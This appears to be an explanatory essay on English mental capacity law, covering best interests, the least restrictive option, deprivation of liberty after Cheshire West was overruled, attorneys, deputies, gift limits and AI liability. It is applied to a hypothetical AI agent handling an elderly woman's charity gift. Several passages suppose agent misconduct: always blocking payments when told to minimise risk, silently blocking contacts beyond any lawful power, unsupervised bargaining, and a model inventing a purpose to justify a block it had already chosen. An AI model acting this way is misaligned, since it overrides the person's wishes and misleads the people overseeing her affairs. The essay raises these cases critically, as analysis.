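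Without supervision, the agents might also start to bargain. Software built to complete tasks may treat £20 and £400 as opening offers, and the agents could settle on £100 before anyone had read a message. That sum might be right for Mrs A, but the agreement would not be evidence that it was. The Code cautions that what people agree on, even people who know her, may not be in her best interests. Consulting through agents also creates a privacy problem, because whatever Mrs A's agent reveals is then in a system that takes instructions from someone who expects to inherit.

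### A daughter who inherits and a friend at the charity

Software can send the questions, chase people who don't answer, transcribe the calls and check the dates people give against bank statements. Deciding how far to believe each person is much harder. The Code suggests considering how long each person has known Mrs A and what their relationship is. An agent can calculate how long, but its records may not show that Mrs A and her daughter barely spoke for ten of those years, or that the friend is repeating something the daughter told her.

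Mrs A's daughter, who expects to inherit, opposes the gift, while Mrs A's friend, who works at the charity, supports it. The larger gift would give the charity an extra £4,560 a year, and if Mrs A would otherwise save that money, her daughter would lose the same amount. The friend may not gain personally, but she is hardly neutral. The Code says that people with conflicting interests should not be cut out of the process, but that their interests must not overly influence it. Its example is heirs being consulted about care or medical treatment. There is more reason for caution here because the daughter's gain depends directly on the decision.

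If the person consulted has an interest in the outcome, that affects how strong their answer is as evidence, and the effect depends on which answer they give. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mrs A, when she had capacity, wanted to give more. Her daughter would say "she never wanted to" 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That answer raises the chance that Mrs A never wanted to give more from 50% to only 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). But if the daughter says her mother did want to give more, which could cost the daughter money, the chance that this is true rises to 80% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1)). These percentages are invented, and estimating them for a real daughter means judging her character. A model could supply numbers, but the decision-maker would have no good reason to trust them.

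It helps to ask for facts that somebody can check. If the daughter says the bills are £1,050 a month, the bank statements will show whether she is right, whatever she hopes to inherit. If she says the gift would waste her inheritance, that is her own interest and shouldn't count in itself. Her inheritance would count if Mrs A had wanted to leave her money, since section 4(6) covers Mrs A's wishes and the Code mentions obligations to dependants and effects on other people.

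The friend's job doesn't disqualify her from being consulted. In one of the Code's scenarios, a father investing compensation for his brain-damaged daughter, Anita, talks to her former colleagues at an overseas charity and learns which companies she would have refused to support. Mrs A's friend may know Mrs A as well as those colleagues knew Anita. The decision-maker should ask the friend what Mrs A said, when she said it, and who first mentioned £400. If the friend mentioned it first, she may have influenced Mrs A's insistence, and her support adds little weight to it.

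The two may not contradict each other, because Mrs A could love the animals and still be unable to afford the gift. A record of "one for, one against" would omit this possibility. The agent should record each person's own words, the date and any interest that person has in the outcome, and separate what they report about Mrs A from what they recommend. It should also list anyone the decision-maker chose not to consult, and why. If the disagreement continues, the Code's options include an advocate, a case conference and mediation, with the court as a last resort.

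The decision-maker must still reach a conclusion, and it is good practice to write down the reasons. Under the Code, this is particularly important for care staff who go against the views of somebody they consulted. If the decision-maker settles on £100, both women are likely to object, and the daughter should be able to read why her figures ruled out £400 and why her inheritance was not a reason to reject £100.

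## Choosing the less restrictive option

Suppose Mrs A's attorney has consulted both women and is thinking of sending the charity £100 a month. The attorney must first apply the last of the Act's five principles, section 1(6), which *Re HB (Appointment of Personal Welfare Deputy)* (Cobb, 2026) sets out in full. It requires the attorney to consider whether another course would serve the purpose "as effectively" while restricting Mrs A's rights and freedom to act less.

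The decision-maker must consider the less restrictive option but may still reject it. It may achieve the purpose less well, and so not be "as effective", or it may not be in the person's best interests, which remain the test for the decision. A weekly phone call about her spending would leave Mrs A in control of every payment, but if she dreaded the calls, a fixed limit might suit her better even though it restricts her more.

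Judges often shorten the rule, as Cobb does in the same judgment when he writes that the court's task is to "apply the least restrictive option". The short version is harmless among lawyers who know the section, but it would be a bad instruction for software. Like an instruction to minimise risk, it leaves out what the decision is for. An agent told to choose the least restrictive option would always pay the £400, because paying it restricts nothing, and an agent told to minimise risk would always block the payment.

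### Four steps

The Act doesn't number any steps here, but the wording of section 1(6) implies an order:

1. Fix the purpose.
2. List the available options.
3. Drop the options that do not achieve the purpose.
4. Compare what the remaining options restrict, and look for a good reason before passing over the mildest.

Each step needs some judgement. "Protect Mrs A's money" and "make sure Mrs A can heat her flat" are both sensible purposes, and no fact about her bank account determines which one to use. At the third step, someone has to decide how much worse an option can perform and still count as equally effective. If a monthly reminder would catch nearly every mistake that a block would prevent, whether the remaining mistakes matter depends on how large they are.

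The fourth step compares restrictions that have no common unit of measurement. A spending cap limits what Mrs A can do, while letting her daughter read her messages doesn't stop her doing anything but invades her privacy. Section 1(6) covers both, because it refers to rights as well as freedom of action. Appealing to "autonomy" won't settle the comparison. Cobb calls the word over-used and too elastic for deciding whether to appoint a deputy, and finds dignity and quality of life more concrete. The practical question is which of the two Mrs A would mind more, and she can probably still answer it.

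Software could help list the options and their drawbacks, but it would need checking for a bias towards control. In the Turkish study of court referrals, the models often chose an imposed guardianship over one the person had requested, although the files they were given left out the requests.

### Options that exist

The leading case on the second step is *N v ACCG* (2017). The parents of a young man with profound disabilities wanted him to visit their home, but the local health body would not fund the trained carers this would have needed. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Protection could not override that refusal by declaring the visits to be in his best interests. Hilder (2026), in *XY, Re*, quotes Lady Hale's explanation that the court makes the decision that the person could have made, and has "no greater power to oblige others to do what is best" than he would have had. Cobb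 makes the same point about deputies, who cannot compel a public body to create an option.

Hilder's case adds a qualification about which options count as available. XY, a 29-year-old man, needed controls on his internet use, and the local authority had decided not to pay a specialist firm for them. A health body argued that the decision shouldn't rest with XY's family because the authority was responsible for commissioning such services. Hilder replied that this confused who decides with which options are available. The family could have arranged the technical controls themselves, so the authority's funding decision did not remove that option.

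Extending this to an AI agent is an inference, as are the other applications to software below. Developers decide which options an agent shows. If it shows only "pay" and "block", the attorney may think these are the only options, even though Mrs A's bank could set a limit and the charity could agree to a smaller gift. An agent should therefore also list options that it can't carry out itself.

### Restraint and the front door

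A carer who restrains the person must do more than consider a milder course. Section 6 of the Act defines restraint as using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. To keep the protection of section 5, the carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

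Holding back £400 doesn't restrict Mrs A's movement, so it isn't restraint. A smart lock that her agent keeps shut at night probably is restraint, even if she never tries the door. If she has twice walked out in her nightdress in January, the risk is serious. But an alarm that wakes somebody in the house might prevent the harm just as well, in which case the lock isn't necessary. An agent's refusal to book her a taxi is harder to classify, because she could still ring for one herself, unless the agent also places her calls.

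### The end of the acid test

A deprivation of liberty is more serious than restraint. Someone with the legal power to do so must authorise it, and the person must be able to challenge it in court. 39 Essex Chambers' *The AGNI Reference (Deprivation of Liberty) [2026] UKSC 16* (2026) notes that the Act defines the term by reference to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cheshire West* set the "acid test" for deprivation of liberty that applied from 2014. A person who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements met the test if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that applications for authorisation rose dramatically. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in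 a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026), the test came to cover about 400,000 people in England and Wales.

On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, ending the test, in a case from Northern Ireland. The health minister there wanted to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity could validly consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings, and the justices held that he could. Court of Protection judges received a note that morning, *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), stating that the old decision "is not good law and cannot be followed".

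Decision-makers must now start from the person's actual situation and consider many factors, none of them decisive. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces the court's list, which includes the type, duration and effects of the measure and how carers implement it. How normal the setting is also counts, and the purpose of the measure can too. A woman who lives at home and goes out with support is in a different position from a patient in a secure hospital, even if both are under supervision all day. The acid test did not account for that difference, or for limits that come from the person's own condition rather than from anyone's control.

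The other change concerns consent. The old approach treated a person without legal capacity as unable to consent to confinement. Now, showing that she accepts her living arrangements can count as valid consent. But nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude, and the court added that mere compliance may not be enough.

The first cases suggest that the new test is hard to apply. In *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, the judge thought it "very likely" that P was deprived of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers find this hard to reconcile with the ruling, because the Supreme Court said that MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case, had not been deprived of her liberty, and P's restrictions seem milder than hers. A case about a pregnant woman, HH, caused less disagreement. Her care plan allowed for up to six staff at once and for physical and chemical restraint, and she was likely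 to object. The hospital trusts' barrister recognised that any restraint would support her care and probably be brief, but accepted that in these circumstances the restrictions amounted to a deprivation of liberty, and the Official Solicitor agreed.

A developer could have turned the acid test into two yes-or-no questions. The court had some sympathy with the wish for such a clear line but thought this one too crude, so there is no longer a formula to program.

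### The charities' objection

The National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, which had intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Local Government Lawyer reports their concern that people who no longer count as deprived of liberty will lose protections including independent checks, an advocate and automatic access to legal aid. They pointed to past abuse scandals in closed care settings and said that the ruling makes it easier for abuse to go unnoticed. In court they also argued that because many people's feelings about their care are difficult or impossible to establish, nobody should ever infer consent from feelings or lack of objection.

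The justices answered that other laws protect vulnerable people, and that stretching the meaning of Article 5 to secure regular reviews "puts the cart before the horse". They also thought it disrespectful to ignore what some people can say about their own lives because others can't. Doing so might lead to needless, intrusive interference with people who are content. Some practitioners welcomed the judgment. One contribution listed in Open Justice Court of Protection's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty* calls it "an opportunity returning us to common sense" in its title.

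The court's reading of Article 5 is persuasive, but it doesn't really remove the charities' practical worry. If carers wrongly think a resident is content, she may lose the independent review that would have found the mistake. The justices acknowledged how hard it can be to tell whether someone agrees, and left the details to further guidance. As of September, the health department had not published the guidance it had promised.

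### Reading acceptance from behaviour

Software could provide useful evidence to help fill this gap. An assessor visits for an hour, while sensors could record all year how often a resident tries the door, when she cries and how she sleeps. But collecting these records is much easier than concluding from them that she accepts where she lives.

One reason is that the signs can be unique to one person. HB, the 22-year-old in Cobb's case, doesn't speak, and his parents have learned his cues over many years. His mother told the court that new professionals take a long time to become attuned to him. A model trained on other people would start with the same disadvantage. To train it on recordings of HB, someone who already understands him would have to label them, and the model would then learn that person's mistakes too.

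People also disagree about what a behaviour means. 39 Essex Chambers describe a case about FHR, a man with a severe brain injury, whose family believed that he cried when his father spoke of Allah and smiled when somebody mentioned his football team. The judge found that these were reflexes. The dispute was about awareness, not acceptance, but software that scored a smile as contentment would have produced the same interpretation as the family's without detecting that anyone disputed it.

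A record of agreement also does not show how the agreement came about. In *CP v Spain* (2026), police spent more than an hour persuading a couple that the woman should go to hospital to give birth, as a court had ordered. At 4.50 p.m. she accepted that she had to go. The European Court of Human Rights found no coercion that amounted to a loss of liberty, but it had to examine the whole hour to reach that view, and an agent's log might record only that she agreed at 4.50 p.m.

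Even an accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 20% of the 400,000 people object to where they live, and that software detects 90% of those who do. It would then record 8,000 objectors as content. The percentages are invented, and acceptance is only one factor in the test. Such errors would be hard to find, though, because a record of contentment makes a review less likely. It would be safer to let signs of objection prompt a visit, but never to cancel a visit because of signs of contentment alone.

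Mrs A's acceptance of a spending cap wouldn't be valid consent in this sense, but it would still count as one of her present feelings under section 4(6). If she closed the notification without reading it, she wouldn't have accepted the cap.

### Restrictions on a phone and a bank account

Limits on someone's phone or money are unlikely to amount to a deprivation of liberty. Hilder cites a 2023 decision about a child, in which MacDonald held that restricting internet and social media use affects the right to private and family life, not physical liberty. If the same is true for adults, nobody has to authorise a digital restriction as a deprivation of liberty. But the restriction still affects the person's rights, so section 1(6) applies.

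XY, who has autism and a learning disability among other conditions, had uploaded sexualised content of himself and given his full name and address to strangers online. In May 2024 a mental health co-ordinator removed every restriction on his devices without consulting anyone. A month later a social worker recorded that his time on his device was putting his wellbeing at risk, and mentioned poor sleep and scams. Removing them all was the least restrictive option, but it didn't keep him safe. In November 2025 Hilder made an interim declaration that it was in his best interests for his carers to regulate his internet use under an agreed plan.

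The court also had to decide who could make that decision. XY's parents and brothers were his welfare deputies, with authority to decide whether he took part in "particular leisure or social activities". They argued that this included internet use, but Hilder held that it did not. She followed *Re A* (2019), in which Cobb had treated internet and social media use as a separate matter, partly because including it under "care" or "contact" might take away too much of a disabled person's independence. Deputies therefore need express authority to make decisions about internet and social media use.

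By the same reasoning, permission to manage Mrs A's shopping would not allow an agent to filter her messages. *Re A* only partly fits her situation, though, because Cobb also thought it impractical to separate social uses of the internet from entertainment or learning. Almost everything Mrs A does goes through her agent, so treating "internet use" as one decision could cut her off from her shopping, her friends and her bank account at once.

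In July 2026 the Court of Appeal decided *Re HB*, a case about a different family. Cobb described Hilder's ruling on internet use without criticising it, and agreed with her that the court can make a decision even when a deputy has authority to make it. But he made welfare deputies easier to appoint, and kept only five of the principles from an earlier case that Hilder had relied on. One of the principles he dropped was that regarding a deputy as less restrictive than informal joint decisions distorts the Act. For someone like HB, whose parents understand him best, a formal appointment may now be the option that gives him more say.

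Four digital restrictions are likely to come up for Mrs A, and each has a milder form that may do the same job:

| Restriction | What it limits | A milder form |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | what she can buy or give | a cap that applies only to new recipients |
| Delay | when she can act | a delay only above a sum she chose herself |
| Blocked contact | whom she hears from | a warning before she answers an unknown caller |
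| Monitoring | her privacy | a monthly total for the attorney, without the messages |

Blocking a contact is the easiest of these to underestimate. Under section 20 of the Act, only the court can prohibit a named person from having contact with someone who lacks capacity, and it can't give a deputy that power. An agent that silently drops calls from Mrs A's friend at the charity would be doing something even a deputy can't be authorised to do. A filter for unknown numbers is less of a problem because it isn't aimed at anyone in particular.

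Electronic monitoring doesn't stop a person from doing anything, but the Supreme Court included it among the measures that carers may overuse, misuse or abuse. If the attorney only needs to know whether Mrs A can pay her bills, a monthly total would serve that purpose as well as a copy of every message would.

### Five ways to handle the gift

Suppose Mrs A's bills are £1,050 a month, she has no savings, and a boiler repair would cost £600. The table lists five options, from least to most restrictive. The last column shows how far the charity's first-year total would fall short of the £4,800 she wants to give.

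| Option | Left each month | Shortfall in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £400, with a monthly reminder | £50 | £0 |
| Pay £400 for three months, then £20 unless the attorney renews it | £50, then £430 | up to £3,420 |
| Pay £100 | £350 | £3,600 |
| Keep paying £20 and talk to her again after two months | £430 | up to £4,560 |
| Cancel the gift and block the charity | £450 | £4,800 |

The order of the middle options is debatable. The three-month trial and the £100 gift differ by only £180 over the year, and the trial may be harsher if Mrs A would be very upset to see a £400 gift cut to £20. Blocking clearly belongs at the bottom, because it stops her giving the £20 she has given for decades and may cut her off from her friend.

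The attorney now has to drop the options that don't achieve the purpose, and the result depends on how somebody has stated it:

| Purpose | Options that achieve it, mildest first |
|---|---|
| Give the animals what she asks to give | £400 |
| Have £600 for the boiler after six months | £400 for three months; £100; £20 for now; block |
| Have £600 for the boiler after two months | £100; £20 for now; block |
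| Send no extra money until someone has checked who prompted the request | £20 for now; block |
| Send the charity nothing | block |

Each option is the best choice under one of these purposes. Changing "six months" to "two months" rules out the trial, because the trial would leave her with only £100 after two months. Cutting the gift from £100 to £20 would not fill the boiler fund any sooner, since she reaches £600 in the second month either way. If the purpose is to fill that fund, section 1(6) therefore gives the attorney a good reason to prefer £100.

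The attorney should be suspicious of the first and last purposes, because each describes a single option in other words and so only that option can achieve it. A language model could easily write such a purpose if asked to justify a block it had already recommended. It is better for a person to write down the purpose before the software lists any options, then rerun the comparison with the purpose reworded. If a different option ranks first, the software can't settle the matter, and the attorney has to choose between the purposes by going back to Mrs A's wishes and her other interests under section 4.

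Having £600 within two months seems a reasonable aim for someone with no savings and an old boiler. If her bills were £800 instead of £1,050, she would have the £600 by then even with the full £400 gift, and the boiler would not be a reason for the attorney to send less than she asked.

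## Who may lawfully decide, and who answers for it

Mrs A's attorney can settle on £100 for her because, while she had capacity, she signed a document giving the attorney power over her money. She signed no such document for her AI agent, which works from instructions she typed into an app. In English law, such instructions may lose their legal force once she no longer has the capacity to give them.

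### When an agent's authority ends

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts and payments. The agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal loses capacity, since an agent can't do what the principal can't. Two old cases deal with who bears the cost if nobody notices the loss of capacity in time.

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy goods on his account. The husband became insane, and his wife kept ordering from the tradesman, who didn't know about the illness. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal held that he had to. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal guide, still cites the case for the rule that a principal may have to honour an agent's dealings if he had presented the agent as having authority and the other party didn't know he had lost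 capacity.

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the agents paid. Solicitors took a series of steps in a lawsuit without knowing that their client was by then certified as being of unsound mind. The court made them personally liable for the other side's costs, because anyone who acts for another person implicitly guarantees that they have the authority to do so. It didn't matter that the solicitors were unaware of the problem. (The rule is not completely settled. In *Blankley*, in 2015, the Court of Appeal held that a client's loss of capacity had not ended her solicitors' contract with her, and left the point about authority open.)

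The American rule gives agents more protection. Under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, an agent loses the authority to do an act when the principal loses the capacity to do it, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable.

No court has applied these rules to an AI system, so everything this section says about how they apply to software, including Mrs A's agent, is inference. Software is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. Either its payments count as Mrs A's own acts, like a standing order, or the company that runs it is her agent. On either reading, the instructions depend on her.

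Suppose that while she had capacity she told the agent to pay the charity £20 a month and to "buy whatever I need for the house". If she then loses capacity for both kinds of decision, the agent will carry on as before. The £20 payment at least carries out a decision she made while she could. The shopping instruction is harder to justify, because the agent makes a new choice every week on behalf of someone who could not make it herself. Section 7 of the Act obliges her to pay a reasonable price for necessary food, but doesn't authorise anyone to order it.

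The English rule, applied strictly, would require the agent to stop paying Mrs A's gas bill on the day she lost capacity, even though nobody could identify that day. The American rule suits software better because it applies to each act separately and depends on notice, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as notice. An agent that reads Mrs A's email may find a letter from the memory clinic, but a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is not notice that she has permanently lost the capacity to buy milk. Until a court gives more guidance, a sensibly designed agent would keep paying existing bills, refuse new or larger commitments once there is serious doubt about her capacity, and prompt someone to find out who has formal authority.

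### Powers that survive the loss of capacity

Any authority given by contract would lapse too, so better drafting could not solve this problem. In the Court of Protection's *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* (2023), Hayden called powers that survive incapacity "creatures of statute". Parliament first allowed them in 1985, and only for decisions about money. Other countries were working on the same problem. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Termination of Agencies* came out of a study, begun in 1974, of whether to introduce such a power there.

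The lasting power of attorney replaced the 1985 version in October 2007 and can also cover care and treatment. It has no effect until the Public Guardian, the official who keeps the register, registers it. By 2023 the Public Guardian was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 applications a day, compared with fewer than 10,500 registrations in the whole of 2007.

Under section 10 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney must be an adult or, if the power covers only property and financial affairs, a trust corporation, which is a company that meets legal conditions for administering trusts. An AI agent is neither, and naming one on the form could invalidate the whole power. If Mrs A appointed her daughter and her AI agent without saying how they should act, the appointment would be joint by default. One ineligible joint attorney prevents the power from being created, so her daughter would have no authority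 either. If Mrs A had written "jointly and severally", only the agent's appointment would fail. The Public Guardian ought to notice the mistake before registration, but by then Mrs A might no longer have the capacity to sign a new form.

The two kinds of power also start at different times. A welfare attorney may act only when the donor (the person who granted the power) lacks capacity for the decision, or when the attorney reasonably believes that the donor lacks it. A property attorney may act while the donor still has capacity, unless the document says otherwise. Mrs A's daughter could therefore be properly running her mother's bank account while Mrs A can still decide about the gift herself.

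The agent might receive conflicting instructions. If the daughter sets a £50 limit and Mrs A, with capacity, asks for £400, Mrs A's decision should prevail, because her daughter's power comes from her and she can revoke it while she has capacity to do so. Software that ranks an attorney's login above the user's would wrongly apply the £50 limit, since a registered power proves that the daughter is the attorney but not whether her mother can decide.

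### Care without an appointment

Most everyday care needs no attorney. Section 5 protects someone who acts in connection with a person's care or treatment, provided they first take reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity in the matter. When they act, they must also reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the act is in her best interests. The law then treats them as if she had been able to consent and had consented, so a care worker who washes a confused patient under these conditions isn't committing an assault.

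Cobb emphasised in *Re HB* that section 5 gives nobody a right to make decisions. It only prevents liability. It doesn't excuse negligence, and it doesn't cover an act that conflicts with a decision an attorney or deputy has made within their authority. (There is an exception for keeping someone alive, or preventing a serious deterioration, while a court considers the matter.)

For the carer to have a reasonable belief, she must actually hold it and have adequate grounds for it. Section 4(9) applies the same standard to anyone other than a court who makes a best-interests decision after going through the checklist. An agent that acts alone creates a timing problem, because section 5 requires the carer to hold the belief "when doing the act". If the agent rearranges Mrs A's care visits at three in the morning, the carer is asleep and has formed no belief about the change. She might say that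 her belief dates from March, when she set the rule the agent was following. But that belief was about Mrs A in March, and Mrs A may be far more lucid when the agent applies the rule in June.

The legal position is better when a carer reads the software's report before acting, because a person then holds a belief. A probability score alone won't make that belief reasonable, so the carer should compare the report with what Mrs A told her that morning.

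Section 5 will seldom help with money. Cobb said that the Act has no comparable provision for property and affairs, and that nobody may use a person's finances without authority. This is slightly overstated, because section 8 lets a carer pay for an act of care with money in the person's possession. A carer can take £10 from Mrs A's purse to buy her lunch, but can't draw on her bank account. Most of what Mrs A's agent does is pay for things, so section 5, the Act's most flexible route, doesn't cover most of its work.

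### Deputies after *Re HB*

If Mrs A never made a lasting power of attorney and no longer has the capacity to make one, somebody can apply to the Court of Protection, which may make the decision itself or appoint a deputy. Under section 16, the court should prefer to make the decision itself, and a deputy's powers must be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection clarifies the limits of welfare deputyship* (2026) explains that a deputy has only the authority that the court's order expressly gives.

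Because section 5 doesn't cover money, deputies who manage money are far more common than those who make welfare decisions. In 2025 the Office of the Public Guardian received over 12,500 orders appointing deputies for property and affairs, and 174 for personal welfare.

The Court of Appeal's decision in July 2026 may raise the second number. HB's parents applied in June 2025 to be his welfare deputies, and nobody opposed them. The first judge refused, partly because he thought informal cooperation between the family and the professionals had worked well. Cobb found that the evidence showed the opposite. The local authority had accepted HB's school only on the eve of a tribunal hearing, and later proposed a wholly unsuitable college for economic reasons. He allowed the appeal and left another judge to decide the order's scope and duration.

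He was wary of laying down guidelines, but listed features that may justify an appointment:

- the applicant has a special relationship with the person and a special ability to understand them
- a deputy would be likely to give more effect to the person's own wishes, beliefs and values
- a series of decisions is likely
- the person is moving from children's to adult services
- public bodies have failed, or threaten to fail, to apply the Act properly
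- decisions will need to be prompt and agile.

Software is good at handling a long series of decisions quickly. But the need for such decisions is a reason to appoint somebody eligible. Under section 19, a deputy must be an adult or, for property and affairs only, a trust corporation, and must consent to the appointment. An agent could help HB's parents keep track of appointments and correspondence, while the parents still made the decisions.

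In the same case, Alex Ruck Keene, who appeared for the Official Solicitor as a neutral adviser to the court, argued that the Act had deliberately rejected guardianship, in which one person takes charge of another's life. The court still allowed the appeal, but his concern applies strongly to software. An agent that chose Mrs A's meals, answered her friends and ran her bank account would have more control over her daily life than most deputies do, and nobody would have had to justify giving it that power.

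### Decisions nobody may make for her

The Act does not allow anyone, including the court, to make certain decisions on another person's behalf. Section 27 excludes consent to marriage, a civil partnership or sexual relations, to a child's adoption, and to fertility treatment that requires consent under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. It also excludes discharging the person's parental responsibilities, except over a child's property. Section 28 leaves psychiatric treatment to the Mental Health Act where Part 4 of that Act regulates it. Section 29 excludes voting. Under section 62, nothing in the Act changes the law on murder, manslaughter or assisting suicide.

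A better preference predictor would not entitle an agent to make these decisions. If Mrs A had voted for the same party for fifty years, a model could predict her vote with near certainty, but it would still be unlawful for anyone to cast it for her. The agent may remind her about polling day or help her read a leaflet. It should leave a marriage proposal in her inbox for her to answer. That rule is worth building in, because the instruction "answer my messages" would otherwise seem to cover the proposal.

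### How much an attorney can leave to software

According to the Code of Practice, attorneys may take expert advice, but they generally can't let someone else make a decision the donor appointed them to make unless the donor specifically authorised it. They may have limited scope to delegate tasks the donor would not have expected them to do personally, but they usually can't delegate decisions that depend on their discretion.

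Mrs A's daughter, if she is the attorney, can therefore let the agent pay a gas bill she has approved or sort two years of bank statements. She can't tell it to "give the charity whatever seems right". A fixed rule, such as "pay £100 each month unless the balance is below £600", falls between these cases. The daughter has made the decision, and the agent only applies it. If the rule becomes "pay £100 unless Mum seems to have changed her mind", the agent has to interpret Mrs A's state of mind each month, and the daughter has delegated that judgement. A rough test is whether two people given the same rule and bank balance would always make the same payment.

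Mrs A could try to authorise more by adding a clause that mentions an AI agent, similar to the one donors often add when they want an investment manager to choose shares without consulting the attorney each time. But under section 10(8), the document cannot give an attorney power to appoint a substitute or successor, so the daughter could not hand over her role to the software. If a clause appears to be ineffective, the Public Guardian must refer it to the court, which can remove it.

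The agent's authority would also end when the daughter's did. A property attorney's appointment ends if the attorney dies, becomes bankrupt, gives up the role or loses capacity. Attorneys are often the donor's husband or wife and may be just as old. If Mr A, aged 81, had set the agent's rules and then developed dementia himself, the agent would be following instructions from two people who could no longer check them. An agent acting for an attorney therefore needs to check periodically whether the attorney can still act.

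### The £400 under section 12

Mrs A doesn't need anyone's permission for the gift if she has the capacity to make it. If she lacks that capacity, whether the gift can be made depends on who is deciding.

| Who decides | Who can hold the role | Power over the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Carer relying on section 5 | anyone acting in connection with her care or treatment | none |
| Welfare attorney | an adult | none |
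| Property attorney | an adult or a trust corporation | within section 12 |
| Property deputy | an adult or a trust corporation | only what the court's order allows |
| Court of Protection | a judge | whatever is in her best interests |

Section 12 bans attorneys from making gifts, with two exceptions. They may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people related to or connected with the donor, including the attorney. They may also give to charities that the donor supported or might have been expected to support. In both cases the value must not be unreasonable.

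Mrs A's animal charity qualifies, so the difficulty is the value of the gifts. Section 12 refers to the value of "each such gift", but the attorney must take the circumstances into account, including the other eleven payments that year. The attorney therefore shouldn't be able to justify the £4,800 total by arguing that each gift is only £400.

If Mrs A has £200,000 in savings, a gift of £4,800 a year is 2.4% of them, and an attorney who knows she wanted to give it could reasonably make it. If she has only her pension, the gift probably exceeds the limit. A gift of £100 a month would take under 7% of her income and be much easier to defend. The case is less clear if she owns her flat, because the flat enlarges her estate but doesn't give her cash for expenses such as a new boiler.

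A gift that passes section 12 must still be in her best interests under section 4. If it fails section 12, the court can authorise it under section 23. An agent could work out the percentages and warn the attorney that a payment is likely to exceed the limit. It should not treat 7%, or any other figure, as the legal limit, because section 12 gives no figure.

### Who keeps watch

The Public Guardian supervises deputies, receives their reports, and can send a visitor to see a deputy, an attorney or the person herself. The Public Guardian also registers attorneys' powers and deals with complaints about attorneys, but the Act imposes no general duty to supervise them. Even for deputies, Cobb described supervision as necessarily limited and largely reactive, because it relies on periodic visits and the deputies' own annual reports. He concluded that the court has to get the order right at the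 start.

If the person lacks capacity to revoke an attorney's power herself, the court can revoke it when the attorney acts outside their authority or against her best interests. The court can also demand accounts and records, and remove a deputy. Under section 44, a carer, attorney or deputy who ill-treats or wilfully neglects the person commits an offence that carries up to five years in prison. An honest mistake about a donation would not be wilful neglect. Someone who left a confused woman entirely to her AI agent, and ignored its warnings that she had stopped ordering food, would face a much greater risk of conviction.

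An agent's complete record of payments could make supervision easier. But if the same software makes the payments and writes the attorney's annual account, an error in one is likely to reappear in the other. Anyone checking the account should compare it with statements that come directly from the bank.

The Public Guardian doesn't seem to have published guidance on AI. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions* explains lasting powers of attorney and deputyship orders to staff in regulated businesses, and could also help developers of AI agents. The nearest official guidance on AI is for judges, their clerks and support staff. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires any use of AI to be consistent with protecting the integrity of the administration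 of justice. Today's Wills and Probate's *Judicial guidance on AI* reports that, under this guidance, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. Attorneys would do well to adopt the same rule.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

An AI system that causes harm can't itself be liable. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) makes no proposals for reform, but points out that many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because it has no legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, owe duties and appear in court. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. The Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but calls it potentially radical and says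 current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, was more confident in existing law. The Society for Computers & Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that the lack of AI-specific legislation doesn't leave victims without remedies. The taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, is not binding but is likely to be influential, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Its scope is limited, though. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by the drafting team of Lavy, Munden and colleagues, dealt with non-deliberate harms in private law. Sharman and Lanzkron's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* reports that the draft left out criminal and public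 law, so it doesn't answer the question about section 44.

According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contracts will usually determine who bears a loss within an AI supply chain, and where no contract applies, the law of negligence often will. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable than the company that builds a specific product with it.

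Suppose Mrs A's agent misreads a message and sends the charity £400 a month for a year, an extra £4,560. A company that sells agents to people in their seventies can foresee that some of them will develop dementia. But English negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss, and usually requires the defendant to have taken on some responsibility for the claimant's affairs. Running her bank payments may well be enough. A claim under her contract with the company would be more direct, though the terms may limit it if consumer law allows them to. If she lacks the capacity to bring the case, her attorney or another suitable person would have to bring it for her, and many families would not think the sum worth a lawsuit.

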